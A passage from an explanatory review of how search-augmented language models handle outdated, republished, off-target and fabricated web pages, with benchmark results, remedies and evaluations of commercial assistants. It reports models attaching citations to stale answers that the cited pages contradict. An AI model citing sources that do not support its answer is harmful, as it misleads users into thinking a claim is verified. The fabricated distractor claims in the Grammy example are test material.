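| Outdated | 64.6 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| Outdated and off-target | 55.6 | 61.8 | 51.4 |
| All four kinds | 43.1 | 43.1 | 34.8 |
| All four kinds, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

GPT-5.4-mini lost 6 points with outdated pages alone. It lost 37 points, more than half of its correct answers, with all four kinds of misleading pages and no web addresses. A test with only outdated pages therefore makes a model look much more reliable than it would be on a web that also has other kinds of misleading pages.

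The effect of off-target pages is the least certain. Replacing some of the outdated pages with off-target ones lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score by 9 points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 16.7), but lowered Qwen3.8-27B's by only 2 points, or three questions. The drops from republished and fabricated pages are much too large to be due to chance.

The prompt may have caused some of these losses. It told the models that the documents would disagree and to use the document dates to find the latest value that still held, but it didn't mention source reliability. A republished page has an old claim and a new date, so a model that chose it was partly following instructions.

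The hardest condition may also be unfair, because a fabricated page shown without its address can look exactly like a real one. Two people checked 30 questions and found that the distractors never kept them from identifying the right answer. But Hu and colleagues concede that some of the other questions may be impossible to answer from the pages given.

### Swapping dates and sources

Hu and colleagues tested how much the models relied on these labels by swapping them between pages without changing the text. Swapping dates between the gold evidence and the outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, while swapping web addresses between the gold evidence and the false pages lowered it by 23.6 points.

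Hu and colleagues conclude that models rely heavily on dates and sources instead of content. The evidence is strong for sources but weaker for dates, because a model that simply chose the newest date would have got almost every question wrong after the swap. The models probably took much of their information about time from the text itself, which often mentions years and events.

It is reasonable for a model to rely somewhat on labels such as a site's name or a page's date. A careful person would also hesitate to believe a report on a site called totally-real-news.info, even if it were true, or to prefer a page marked 2023 over one marked 2025. Relying on a label becomes dangerous when someone can change it without changing the claim, as with a publication date.

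### An example with three misleading new pages

One example from Hu and colleagues concerns the person with the most Grammy wins for Album of the Year. Sound engineers share this award with the artist. Until February 2024 two engineers, Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea, were tied with four wins each. Ghenea then won a fifth, so he is the right answer. A prompt might contain these pages:

| Date shown | Claim | Problem |
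|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Coyne and Ghenea are tied with four wins | Outdated |
| February 2024 | Ghenea has five wins | None |
| 2026 | Taylor Swift has the most wins among artists | Answers a different question |
| 2026 | Coyne and Ghenea are tied with four wins | Old article with a new date |
| 2026 | John Hanes has the record with six wins | False |

A model that sorts results by date and answers from the newest page will be wrong whichever of the three 2026 pages it uses, and each page needs a different check.

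The Swift page's claim is true, but it covers only artists, while the question is about anyone who shared the award. Comparing the claim with the question's exact wording is enough to rule the page out.

A person's number of wins can never go down, so if Ghenea had five in 2024, he can't have four in 2026. The republished page's claim must come from before February 2024, whatever date the page shows. Hu and colleagues similarly told their human reviewers to separate the date of an event from the date of the page that describes it.

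The page about Hanes is the hardest to reject because none of the other dates or numbers rule out six wins. The model has to consider who published the page and whether any other page supports it. If the web address is hidden, the model can only look for support from other pages, which is unreliable if several fabricated pages agree with each other.

### Which remedies work

Hu and colleagues tested three ways of handling the pages before the model answers:

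- **Reranking** scores each page for relevance, multiplies the score by a weight based on age and keeps the top ten.
- **Filtering** makes a separate call to the model, which removes pages that are irrelevant, superseded or untrustworthy. A second call answers from the rest.
- **Structured comparison** has the model extract a possible answer and its evidence from every page, then compare them and choose one.

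The results for GPT-5.4-mini, in percent, were:

| Method | Outdated | Outdated and off-target | All four kinds | All four, addresses hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 64.6 | 55.6 | 43.1 | 34.0 |
| Reranking | 62.5 | 54.9 | 40.3 | 33.3 |
| Filtering | 62.5 | 52.8 | 57.6 | 43.1 |
| Structured comparison | 62.5 | 56.9 | 35.4 | 34.7 |

Filtering recovered about half of the loss when the false pages had visible addresses, and about a quarter when they did not. Qwen3.8-27B had similar gains, rising from 43.1% to 59.0% with visible addresses and from 34.7% to 43.1% without them. With only natural distractors, filtering didn't help GPT-5.4-mini and may have led it to get a few more answers wrong. Two of the paper's tables give conflicting filtering scores for GLM-4.7-Flash, 19.8% and 41.4% for the same condition, so it is unclear whether filtering helped that model or made it much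 worse.

Reranking failed to help GPT-5.4-mini in any condition, and its formula suggests why. The weight of a page that is d days old, counting back from the end of the year in question, is

2^(−(d/365)²)

A page keeps 84% of its score after six months, 50% after a year and 6% after two years. A republished page has a recent date, so it keeps most of its score, while the gold evidence may lose half. The formula usefully gives an undated page the average weight of the dated ones. This penalizes the page less than treating it as the oldest, the rule that removed the jury's 2026 announcement from the Spiel des Jahres prompt.

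The filtering prompt mentions untrustworthy information, while the prompt for direct answers does not, so part of the gain may come from that instruction rather than the extra call. Adding the instruction to the direct-answer prompt would take less compute than filtering, which makes the model read all the pages, about 40,000 to 60,000 tokens on average, before it starts to answer. Hu and colleagues don't report testing this.

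### When sorting by date is safe

Sorting by date is reasonably safe when the question is about the present, every page answers that question, and the dates come from publishers with no reason to fake them. Questions about who holds an office or who won the latest edition of a prize often meet these conditions, provided the results come from established news sites or official pages. For a question about a past year, the search should favour pages that cover that year, even if newer ones exist.

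Sorting results by date is safer than deleting the older ones, because a date limit may remove the only page with the answer. If the pages don't all fit, they should be chosen by relevance first, and by age only when they answer the same question.

The prompt can also ask for these checks in the right order:

```
Today is {date}. Some of the results below may be out of date or wrong.
1. Set aside any result that answers a different question.
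2. For each remaining result, find the date of the event or figure it
   describes. This may be earlier than the publication date.
3. Use the latest event or figure from the period in the question that
   a reliable source supports.
4. If no result covers that period, reply that the results do not
   contain the answer.
```

This wording is untested. A model that looks too hard for outdated claims may start rejecting old pages that are still correct, so it is worth comparing the wording with a plain prompt on questions about both old and recent facts before using it.

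## When the model runs the search itself

FreshPrompt searched once for every question, using the user's exact words. In today's assistants, the model usually decides whether to search, writes the queries and chooses which pages to read in full. It can search again if a query was bad or a fact is missing, but it can also skip a search it needed or answer from an outdated snippet.

### The search loop

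Native search is a search tool that a model's provider builds into its product. OpenAI's developer documentation lists three actions its reasoning models can take: searching the web, opening a page and finding text within a page. The model may answer the question without searching. If it searches, it receives a list of results with snippets and can then answer, search again or open one of the pages. Each result or page it reads joins its context, the text it can draw on for the next step. The loop continues until the model answers or reaches a limit.

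With newer versions of Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude can also write code that filters the results before it reads them.

In a long search, a model reads mostly snippets. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), snippets took up 66–85% of the context of several agents (models that work through a task in many steps), while opened pages took up only 2–16%. The proportions may differ for a simple lookup, but a model that searches for itself evidently relies on snippets almost as much as FreshPrompt did.

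### Whether to search

Early models were poor at judging when they needed to search. For *RetrievalQA*, Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024) collected 1,271 questions that GPT-4 could not answer without looking anything up. Some were RealTimeQA questions from late 2023 and early 2024, some were FreshQA questions whose answers change quickly, and most of the rest were about obscure subjects. They asked each model whether it needed to retrieve information. GPT-3.5 answered yes for 49.3% of the questions, and GPT-4 for 67.6% of a sample of 250.

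Adding today's date and four worked examples to the prompt raised these rates to 86.3% and 83.2%. The date alone raised the average rate across the models tested from 65.8% to 72.4%, and the examples alone raised it to 78.9%. The main test contains only questions that need a search, so a model that always answered yes would score 100%. The 94.1% for Phi-2, a much smaller model, is therefore hard to interpret, because Phi-2 may tend to answer yes whatever the question.

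Newer models search much more readily. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, a paper since revised with experiments from August 2026, tested the native search of four models on 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' cutoffs. Most asked who currently holds some role or office. The models could search up to twice, and the prompt didn't tell them to. Kale also ran a simple fixed pipeline on the same questions. It sent each one to Google, had the same model summarize the titles and snippets of the top two results, and then asked for an answer. All figures are percentages:

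| Model | Questions on which it searched | Correct with native search | Correct with the fixed pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5 | 68.4 | 87.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0 | 60.8 | 85.3 |
| GPT-5 | 92.1 | 71.4 | 90.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9 | 66.2 | 88.1 |

Every answer given without a search was wrong. Skipped searches accounted for about 40% of GPT-5-mini's errors and 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Most of the other errors came from poor queries or sources.

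A fixed pipeline that gives the model two Google snippets beat native search by 19 to 25 points, partly because the pipeline always searches and models with native search sometimes don't. If the pipeline did as well on the questions where a model skipped the search as on the rest, those questions would account for between a quarter and just over half of the gap, depending on the model. The questions also suit the pipeline, because Kale chose ones whose answers should appear in the top one or two results of an ordinary search. The pipeline would probably lose much of its lead on questions that need several searches. The paper's figures are approximate, because some of its tables are inconsistent with each other, particularly for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

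Kale's published prompt doesn't include the date, which may have made skipped searches more common. In a later experiment, described below, every prompt began with the date, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna searched in all 1,747 runs. The models and questions were different, so the date may not be the reason, but adding it takes only a few words. A developer can also use a model that always searches before it replies, such as the search model in OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface.

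Always searching can make a model more likely to answer questions it should decline. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer, such as who won the 2030 World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the share of replies that properly declined to answer the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

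Most of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell by only about 2.5 points. Searching every time seems the better default for questions about recent events, because skipping a search on these questions nearly always leads to a wrong answer.

### Answering from snippets

Once the results arrive, the model has to decide whether the snippets are enough. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) studied this with 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, the latest training cutoff that any of the models' developers reported. The facts are 62 changes to American drug labels, 52 company results and listings, 47 athletes' moves to new clubs, 43 deaths, 13 changes of senior executives and 8 reclassifications of chemicals. Each has an outdated value and a current one, so the researchers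 could tell an outdated answer from other mistakes.

In one of their examples, they gave GPT-5.6 Luna the date, August 8, 2026, and asked whether it was accurate that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. Luna ran one search, limited to PayPal's website, with Chriss's name in the query. It received 18 results, opened none of them and replied that the claim was accurate, citing an outdated article from the site. By the researchers' account, Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1, five months earlier. The query probably contributed to the error, because a search for Chriss on a company website is likely to return old announcements about him.

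The PayPal reply came from Luna, the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, using its native search. Walters and colleagues also ran a controlled test with Luna and six configurations of open-weight (downloadable) models, including one model run both with and without extended reasoning. For each of 223 facts, every search by any model returned the same saved list of ten results from the search company Brave, so differences in the models' queries couldn't affect what they found. The researchers inserted the page with the correct answer into the 62 lists that lacked it, so every list contained the answer.

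The models answered plain questions, such as which club Bernardo Silva plays for, and also checked claims, supplied quotations and looked for the outdated line in a list of facts. In the table below, accuracy covers only the plain questions, while the other two columns cover all the tasks. An unfaithful citation is one where the cited page contradicts the answer. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Accuracy | Answered without opening a page | Unfaithful citations |
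|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, native search | 93.5 | 53.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 91.8 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.4 | 13.4 | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95.4 | 7.9 | 3.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.0 | 64.6 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 89.6 | 56.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.8 | 76.0 | 9.4 |

All of the models did well on the plain questions, with accuracy from 85.8% to 95.4% in the controlled test. On the claims, search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 points over closed-book answering. These scores leave out replies in which the model declined to answer, which favors models that decline more often. For example, gpt-oss-20b scored higher than GLM-5.3-Flash (95.4% to 94.4%) but answered fewer questions correctly (165 out of 173, compared with 201 out of 213).

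The models differed far more in how often they opened pages. In the controlled test, gpt-oss-120b answered without opening a page 2.6% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Qwen3 8B. Luna opened a page in about nine out of ten controlled runs but in fewer than half of its runs with native search. The paper doesn't establish why, but native search returned more results (an average of 23 per search, instead of ten), which may have made the snippets look sufficient.

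Answers from snippets alone were more often stale. These are the pooled results of the controlled test:

| What the model read | Stale answers | Unfaithful citations |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets only | 87 of 1,366 (6.4%) | 62 of 962 (6.4%) |
| Opened a page but didn't cite it | 17 of 990 (1.7%) | 11 of 683 (1.6%) |
| Opened a page and cited it | 8 of 632 (1.3%) | 29 of 1,258 (2.3%) |

Sports had by far the largest gap. Among the open-weight models, 20.2% of snippet-only sports answers were stale (53 of 262), compared with 2.1% (1 of 48) when the model cited a page it had opened. Those 53 answers were among 87 stale snippet-only answers in the whole test. Without the open-weight models' sports answers, the stale rates fall to about 3.1% for snippets alone and 1.2% for an opened and cited page.

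Citations didn't make stale answers less misleading. When the researchers asked plain questions and requested sources, 27 of the 33 citations attached to stale answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current answers. Anyone who clicked the link would usually have found the correct answer, but the link made the stale one look verified.

Errors may be more common in ordinary use, because most of the test prompts required a fixed final line where the model could say it couldn't verify the answer. In a separate closed-book check, that line made Luna 17.5 points less likely to accept a false claim than when it could answer freely.

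### Does opening the page prevent the error?

The link between reading depth and stale answers is partly correlational because the models chose when to open a page. Answers based only on snippets therefore differ from the others in several ways. Qwen3 8B opened the fewest pages and was the least accurate model, perhaps because it is much smaller than the others. For drug-label questions, snippets rarely contained the correct answer and never contained the outdated one, so models had to open a page and had little chance of picking up a stale answer.

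Some questions are also harder for every model. Prompts that Luna had given stale answers to with native search produced stale answers 12.9% of the time in the controlled test, compared with 5.0% for prompts Luna had got right. Luna opened far fewer pages with native search, but its accuracy on plain questions was no lower, although the search results were also different.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers controlled what the models read. They took 50 athletes who had changed clubs in 2026 and asked three models whether each still played for the old one. The table gives the number of times each model wrongly accepted the old club:

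| Evidence | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results, with pages the model could open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| The athlete's Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

Putting the right page in the prompt almost eliminated stale answers for two models and halved them for Qwen3 8B. Gemma 4 31B had opened no page in any of its 14 failures. But supplying the page also meant that the models didn't have to choose it from a list or read nine competing results, so the experiment doesn't show how many stale answers a model would avoid by opening pages of its own choice.

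Qwen3 8B did worse when it searched than when it had no evidence, accepting 16 outdated claims instead of one. For 70% of the sports facts, a search snippet mentioned the old club, so the results often appeared to support the outdated claim.

Walters and colleagues also tried reminding the models of the task. In a search loop, the model reads pages after it gets the question, so a long page can separate the question from the answer. They reran 157 failed attempts to find the outdated line in a list of facts, this time repeating the full prompt after every page the model opened. This fixed 41 of them (26%). Gemma 4 31B had the lowest rate, with 1 of 22 fixed, and the same model with reasoning had the highest, with 4 of 7.

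The 26% probably overstates the benefit. The researchers reran only the failures and reported no rerun without the reminder, so some of the 41 might have come out right anyway. They also didn't check whether the reminder turned any correct answers wrong. The change is still easy to try, since it only adds the question to the text the model receives with each page.

### Why a model can read the right answer and still give the old one

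Some models gave the old answer even when given the right page. To find out why, the researchers examined how three open-weight models arrived at a club's name. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the result of the one before. The logit lens estimates which words the model would be most likely to produce if it had to answer at a given layer. The researchers used this and a related technique to track the scores of the old and new clubs across the layers.

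Each model received two versions of a prompt listing facts about a player, including his old club. One version also included his current Wikipedia page. For the footballer Anthony Gordon, the list gave his club as Newcastle United, and the page gave it as Barcelona. In Qwen3 8B's late layers, adding the page raised Barcelona's score by about 15.6 and lowered Newcastle's by about 6.0, and the model answered Barcelona. Given the same prompt with the page, gpt-oss-20b still answered Newcastle.

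Even when the model answered wrongly, the page raised the new club's score, though by less than when the model answered correctly, and lowered the old club's score only a little or not at all. In Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b, the new club was typically ahead for part of the upper layers, and then the old club overtook it in the last few. In Gemma 4 31B, the old club went ahead first and stayed ahead.

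These results describe what happens inside the model when it fails, without proving the cause. They cover only sports transfers, and the measurements use only the beginnings of club names. The prompt also stated the old club as a fact, so the page contradicted another part of the prompt as well as the model's training. This may be why gpt-oss-20b kept the old club in 34 of 57 cases here, but accepted it in only 1 of 50 when the prompt contained the page and a claim to check. Developers who include saved notes about a user or a subject in the prompt could have the same problem, so it is worth removing or dating notes that may be out of date.

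### Answer, search again or open a page

After each search, the model can answer, search again or open a page. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, recorded these choices for one GPT-5.4 agent on 100 of the 254 questions in SealQA-Hard. The agent answered every question three times, once each with search results from Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl, which sell search to software developers. The instructions and the tool for opening pages stayed the same. Another model, Kimi K2.6, then labelled each result by whether it contained enough to answer the question.

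Out of 100 questions, the agent got 25 right with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. A sample this small could miss real differences of up to about 10 points. The agent opened at least one page on 65% of questions with Brave, 76% with Tavily and 81% with Firecrawl. Brave's snippets contained the answer to 30 questions, compared with 16 for each of the others, which may explain why the agent opened pages less often with Brave. Brave also returned much more text, with a median of 7,810 tokens of search results per question, compared with 2,704 for Firecrawl.

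Combining the three search services gives 300 runs, which divide as follows:

| What the snippets contained | What the agent did | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Opened a page whose snippet had it | 9 | 5 |
| The answer | Opened none of those pages | 53 | 25 |
| No answer | Opened at least one page | 193 | 45 |
| No answer | Opened nothing | 45 | 1 |

When no snippet contained the answer, the agent answered correctly in only one of the 45 runs in which it opened no pages, compared with 23% of the runs in which it opened pages. The agent chose when to open pages, though, and may have given up on the hardest questions without opening any, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to reading.

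Even when a snippet contained the answer, the agent got only 30 of those 62 runs right. One question asked how many times Blake Shelton won as a coach on the American television show *The Voice* between 2015 and 2023. In the Brave run, one snippet listed his five winning seasons from that period, but others gave his nine wins overall. The agent searched once, opened no pages and answered nine. It could have avoided this mistake by comparing the snippets with the dates in the question, without opening a page.

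At least one of the three runs was correct for 44 questions, compared with 26 for the best single service. Selvam and Ghosh take this as a reason to test sending different questions to different services. But they could identify the correct run only after checking the answers. Three runs of the same service would also vary somewhat, and they didn't measure how much.

The study is small. It covers one agent, and only 25 of the 100 questions have fast-changing answers. One of the two authors checked a sample of Kimi's labels and agreed with 94% of those he or she could judge, but the check didn't directly cover the label for whether a snippet contained the answer.

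Searching again helps up to a point. When Xie and colleagues varied the number of searches that OpenAI's o4-mini could make, its accuracy rose sharply with the first search and levelled off at about seven, while the cost kept rising. The models Kale tested did worse on questions where they searched twice, probably because a model is more likely to search again when the first search has gone badly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 76% right after one search and 27% after two. A limit of two searches may be enough for simple questions about who holds an office, but harder questions need more.

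### When a snippet is enough

The type of question is a good guide to whether the snippets will be enough. Walters and colleagues checked which of their snippets contained the current answer and which contained the outdated one, before adding any missing pages to the lists:

| Subject | Current answer in a snippet | Outdated answer in a snippet |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 91% | 53% |
| Company results and listings | 90% | 44% |
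| Athletes' clubs | 72% | 70% |
| Senior executives | 69% | 62% |
| Chemical classifications | 50% | 13% |
| Drug labels | 8% | 0% |

A quarterly revenue figure is short and belongs to a named quarter, so a snippet that gives the figure and the quarter is usually enough. An athlete's old and new clubs appear about equally often, and a snippet saying that someone plays for a team may be out of date. Drug labels are long, and their details rarely fit in a snippet, so the model has to open the page.

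The stale rates also give a rough idea of what opening pages would cost. If it lowers the rate of stale answers from s to r, a model has to open about

1/(s − r)

pages to avoid one stale answer. With the pooled rates of 6.4% and 1.3%, that is about 20 pages. For the open-weight models' sports answers it is between five and six, and for everything else it is about 50. These numbers assume that reading the page accounts for the whole difference and that one page per question is enough, so the true costs are probably higher. They still suggest that requiring a page makes much more sense for some questions than for others.

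A model can reasonably answer from a snippet if it states the answer in full, makes clear what date or period it applies to, and agrees with the other results. It should open a page in these cases:

- The question asks who currently holds a job, plays for a team or leads an organization, and no snippet gives a recent date for the fact itself.
- The snippets give different answers, or none of them answers the exact question.
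- The user has asked whether a claim is true. The model should also search for the current fact without using the name in the claim, which might have turned up Lores in the PayPal example.
- A mistake could cause harm, as with the dose or side effects of a medicine.

Software can enforce some of this. OpenAI's tool reports each action the model took, so a program can detect when the model opened no page and send the question back with an instruction to read one. The program could also open the page the model cites and check that it supports the answer. In the test where Walters and colleagues requested sources, such a check would have caught most of the stale answers, but it would miss cases like PayPal's, where the cited page was out of date.

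Even when the model is going to open a page, snippets help it choose which one. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), agents chose which sections of documents to read, and removing a 25-token snippet from each section's listing lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points.

Open Deep Search takes a middle course between search snippets and whole pages by giving the model selected passages from each page. *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) compared the three options on CRAG, a set of questions with real web pages, allowing each the same amount of text. Passages beat snippets at every length tested, and beat whole pages by 3.5 to 8.2 points. This is probably because a passage can include the sentences around the answer, which a snippet often cuts off, without the unrelated text on the rest of the page. CRAG isn't limited to recent events, so the advantage may differ for facts that have changed.

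## How commercial search assistants score

A commercial search assistant combines a language model, a search engine and the company's instructions in one product. Perplexity and You.com are examples, as are the versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that search the web. Outsiders usually can't see or change the parts, so a score measures the whole product as it was on the day of the test.

### Perplexity in April 2023

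Vu and colleagues included Perplexity in their first test of FreshPrompt. It then combined GPT-3.5 with Microsoft's Bing search engine, so the closest comparison is GPT-3.5 with FreshPrompt, which took its results from Google. Human markers applied both scoring rules to the answers. The scores, in percent, were:

| Questions | Perplexity, strict | FreshPrompt, strict | Perplexity, relaxed | FreshPrompt, relaxed |
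|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 52.2 | 56.0 | 66.2 | 62.0 |
| Valid premise | 57.2 | 62.5 | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| Fast-changing | 38.4 | 46.4 | 48.8 | 51.2 |
| False-premise | 37.1 | 36.3 | 58.1 | 41.1 |

FreshPrompt had 19 more correct answers than Perplexity under strict scoring, but Perplexity had 21 more under relaxed scoring. Perplexity's lead came entirely from false-premise questions, since both systems got 259 of the 376 valid questions right.

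Perplexity had 70 fewer correct answers under strict scoring than under relaxed scoring, while FreshPrompt had 30 fewer. Vu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Perplexity's answers contain considerable hallucination. They scored its concise answers rather than its detailed ones, so length alone probably does not explain the drop.

FreshPrompt's lead under strict grading may be due to chance. A difference of 19 questions is within the margin of error if only one of the two systems answered correctly on more than about 94 of the 500 questions, which is plausible for systems that use different search engines. Perplexity's lead on false-premise questions under relaxed grading is much too large to be due to chance.

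### Perplexity and You.com in February 2024

By the time Vu and colleagues ran their second test, under relaxed scoring, Perplexity had an online model of its own with 70 billion parameters, and You.com had a similar product. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| System | All questions | Valid premise | Fast-changing | False-premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with FreshPrompt | 80.6 | 80.9 | 67.7 | 79.8 |
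| Mixtral with FreshPrompt | 73.8 | 73.4 | 59.1 | 75.0 |
| Perplexity's online model | 62.8 | 72.6 | 56.7 | 33.1 |
| You.com | 53.4 | 56.9 | 27.6 | 42.7 |

Mixtral scored 11 points higher than Perplexity, which Vu and colleagues highlight as evidence that an open model with FreshPrompt can compete with commercial products. But questions with false premises accounted for 52 of Mixtral's 55 additional correct answers. On valid questions, Mixtral got 276 right and Perplexity 273.

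FreshPrompt's demonstrations included false premises, while Perplexity received only the question. The demonstrations probably account for much of the difference.

The lead would therefore be smaller with a different mix of questions. If f is the share of questions with a false premise, Mixtral's lead in percentage points is

0.8 × (1 − f) + 41.9 × f

This gives 11 points for FreshQA, where about a quarter of the questions have a false premise, but only 5 points if one in ten does and 3 points if one in twenty does. The two systems were about equally good for someone who mostly asks ordinary questions.

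You.com correctly answered 3 of the 49 valid questions that depended on knowledge from 2024, compared with 22 for Perplexity and 15 for GPT-4 without search. You.com may have been skipping searches or relying on old pages. A temporary fault is also possible, since the test took place on a single day.

### What journalists found in 2025

FreshQA mainly tests whether a short answer is right. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organized a study that judged news answers on more criteria, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged whether each answer was accurate, had proper sources, gave enough context and separated fact from opinion.

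The German broadcaster DW, which took part in the study, reports that 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and major factual errors affected 20%. The errors included outdated information, according to an EBU press release (2025).

An answer with correct facts but a poor source could count as having a significant issue, so the 45% is not an error rate in FreshQA's sense. The 20% is closer to one. Like strict scoring, it covers the whole answer, but it leaves out minor errors.

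Gemini also raised the overall rate considerably, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The reviewers knew the news well, but their employers compete with AI assistants for an audience, and judging context or tone involves more opinion than checking a name or a date.

There were some improvements after an earlier BBC study, but the EBU warns in its full report that its combined results can't be compared directly with that study.

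### One model with two search systems

In *LIVENEWSBENCH*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) tested two companies' search products and also tested the same models with a common set of search tools. Their 200 main questions are about news from November and December 2025. GPT-5.1 wrote each question from a group of articles about the same event and was told to make it require information from more than one article. Software discarded questions that GPT-5.1 answered differently the second time, and one of the researchers checked the rest, rejecting about 15%.

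With the common tools, each model could make up to five searches through Tavily and open up to five pages. The company products had no such limits. GPT-4.1 compared the short answers with the reference answers, giving these scores in percent:

| Model | No internet | Common tools | Company's own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 74.0 | 90.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 82.0 | 40.0 |

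GPT-5.2 scored 16 points higher with OpenAI's own search than with the common tools, while Claude scored 42 points lower with Anthropic's. Claude therefore led GPT-5.2 by 8 points with the common tools but trailed it by 50 with the company products.

Zhang and colleagues can only speculate about the reasons, which might include the companies' instructions, the search engines or the number of searches. Claude's 40% seems too low to be typical of the product, because the same model with its own search got over 90% on multiple-choice questions about the news in a 2026 test described below.

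The scores with the common tools are not very stable either. Gemini 3 Pro got 70.0% with a limit of three searches, 60.5% with five and 74.5% with seven. Claude's score dropped from 82.0% to 67.0% when the limit rose from five to seven. A higher limit shouldn't lower scores that much, so something else, such as ordinary variation between runs, probably affected the results. This makes GPT-5.2's 16-point gain less certain than the number of questions suggests.

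Some models also lost points for reasons mostly unrelated to finding news. Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 48.0%, called the tools in the wrong format on 44% of questions, so its score partly reflects how well it followed the tool-use instructions.

The scores without internet access include some good guesses. One question asked which American agency had attacked a Venezuelan dock. Many leading models correctly inferred from the CIA's history of covert operations that it was the CIA.

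### Six chatbots and the same day's news

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models from February 9 to 22, 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 five-option questions for each of six regional BBC services, based on that day's articles. This produced 2,100 questions in six languages. The models received the questions at the same time, with the date and with their companies' search tools turned on. The percentages of correct answers were:

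| Model | English | French | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
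| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 69.0 |

Four of the six assistants scored over 90% on questions about news that was only hours old. Turning off search lowered accuracy on the English questions by 31 points for GPT-5 and 46 points for Grok 4.

The models still got 51–61% of the English questions right without search, far above the 20% expected from random guessing. Some questions don't depend on new information. One Turkish question asked when the district of Keçiören separated from a neighboring district, a fact that came up in coverage of its mayor's resignation.

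The questions were also easier because they were multiple choice. On one day in April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues gave the models the same questions with and without answer options. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71%. Gemini 3 Pro lost 11 points, Grok 4 lost 13 and GPT-4o mini lost 22, but the models' ranking stayed the same.

Random guessing explains only about 3 points of the 16-point average loss. With five options, a model that can answer about 84% of the questions and guesses on the rest would score 86.9%. The options probably help in other ways, for example by supplying names and numbers that the model can search for.

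The free-answer scores are less certain than the main results. They cover a single day, and Gemini 3 Pro answered only 100 questions in four languages, while the other models answered 150. Three language models, including Gemini 3 Pro, marked the answers without a human check. All three agreed on about 95% of the answers, though, so choosing a different marker would change the scores little.

The small differences at the top of the ranking are weak evidence that one assistant is better than another. Gemini 3 Flash finished 0.6 points ahead of Grok 4, but it also wrote the questions, which may have helped it. A model also has an advantage if it can read the article a question is based on. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude never did and GPT-5 almost never did. Suzgun and colleagues note that the BBC restricts automated access to its site and that companies may differ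 in how closely they follow those restrictions.

They also describe ChatGPT as the least accurate of the leading chatbots, but this goes beyond their evidence. They tested GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, two months after GPT-5.2 came out. Many ChatGPT users may have had a newer model by then.

### Lower accuracy in Hindi

Every model scored lowest in Hindi, where the average was 79.3%, compared with 88.9–91.3% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, so Suzgun and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to search. A BBC Hindi article, for example, gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but models found English pages that put it at 10–12% and answered from those.

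English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, but its 3.1% of citations was only slightly more than the 2.2% for Aaj Tak, the leading Hindi news outlet. Search added as little as 15 points to GPT-5's accuracy in Hindi, about half of its gain in English, which is better evidence of a search problem than the citation shares.

Other factors contributed to the gap. BBC Hindi had more articles about local events, transport and education, subjects on which the models did worse in every language. All the searches came from servers in the United States, which may have favored English pages, so users in India might get better results.

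### Errors in finding the right source

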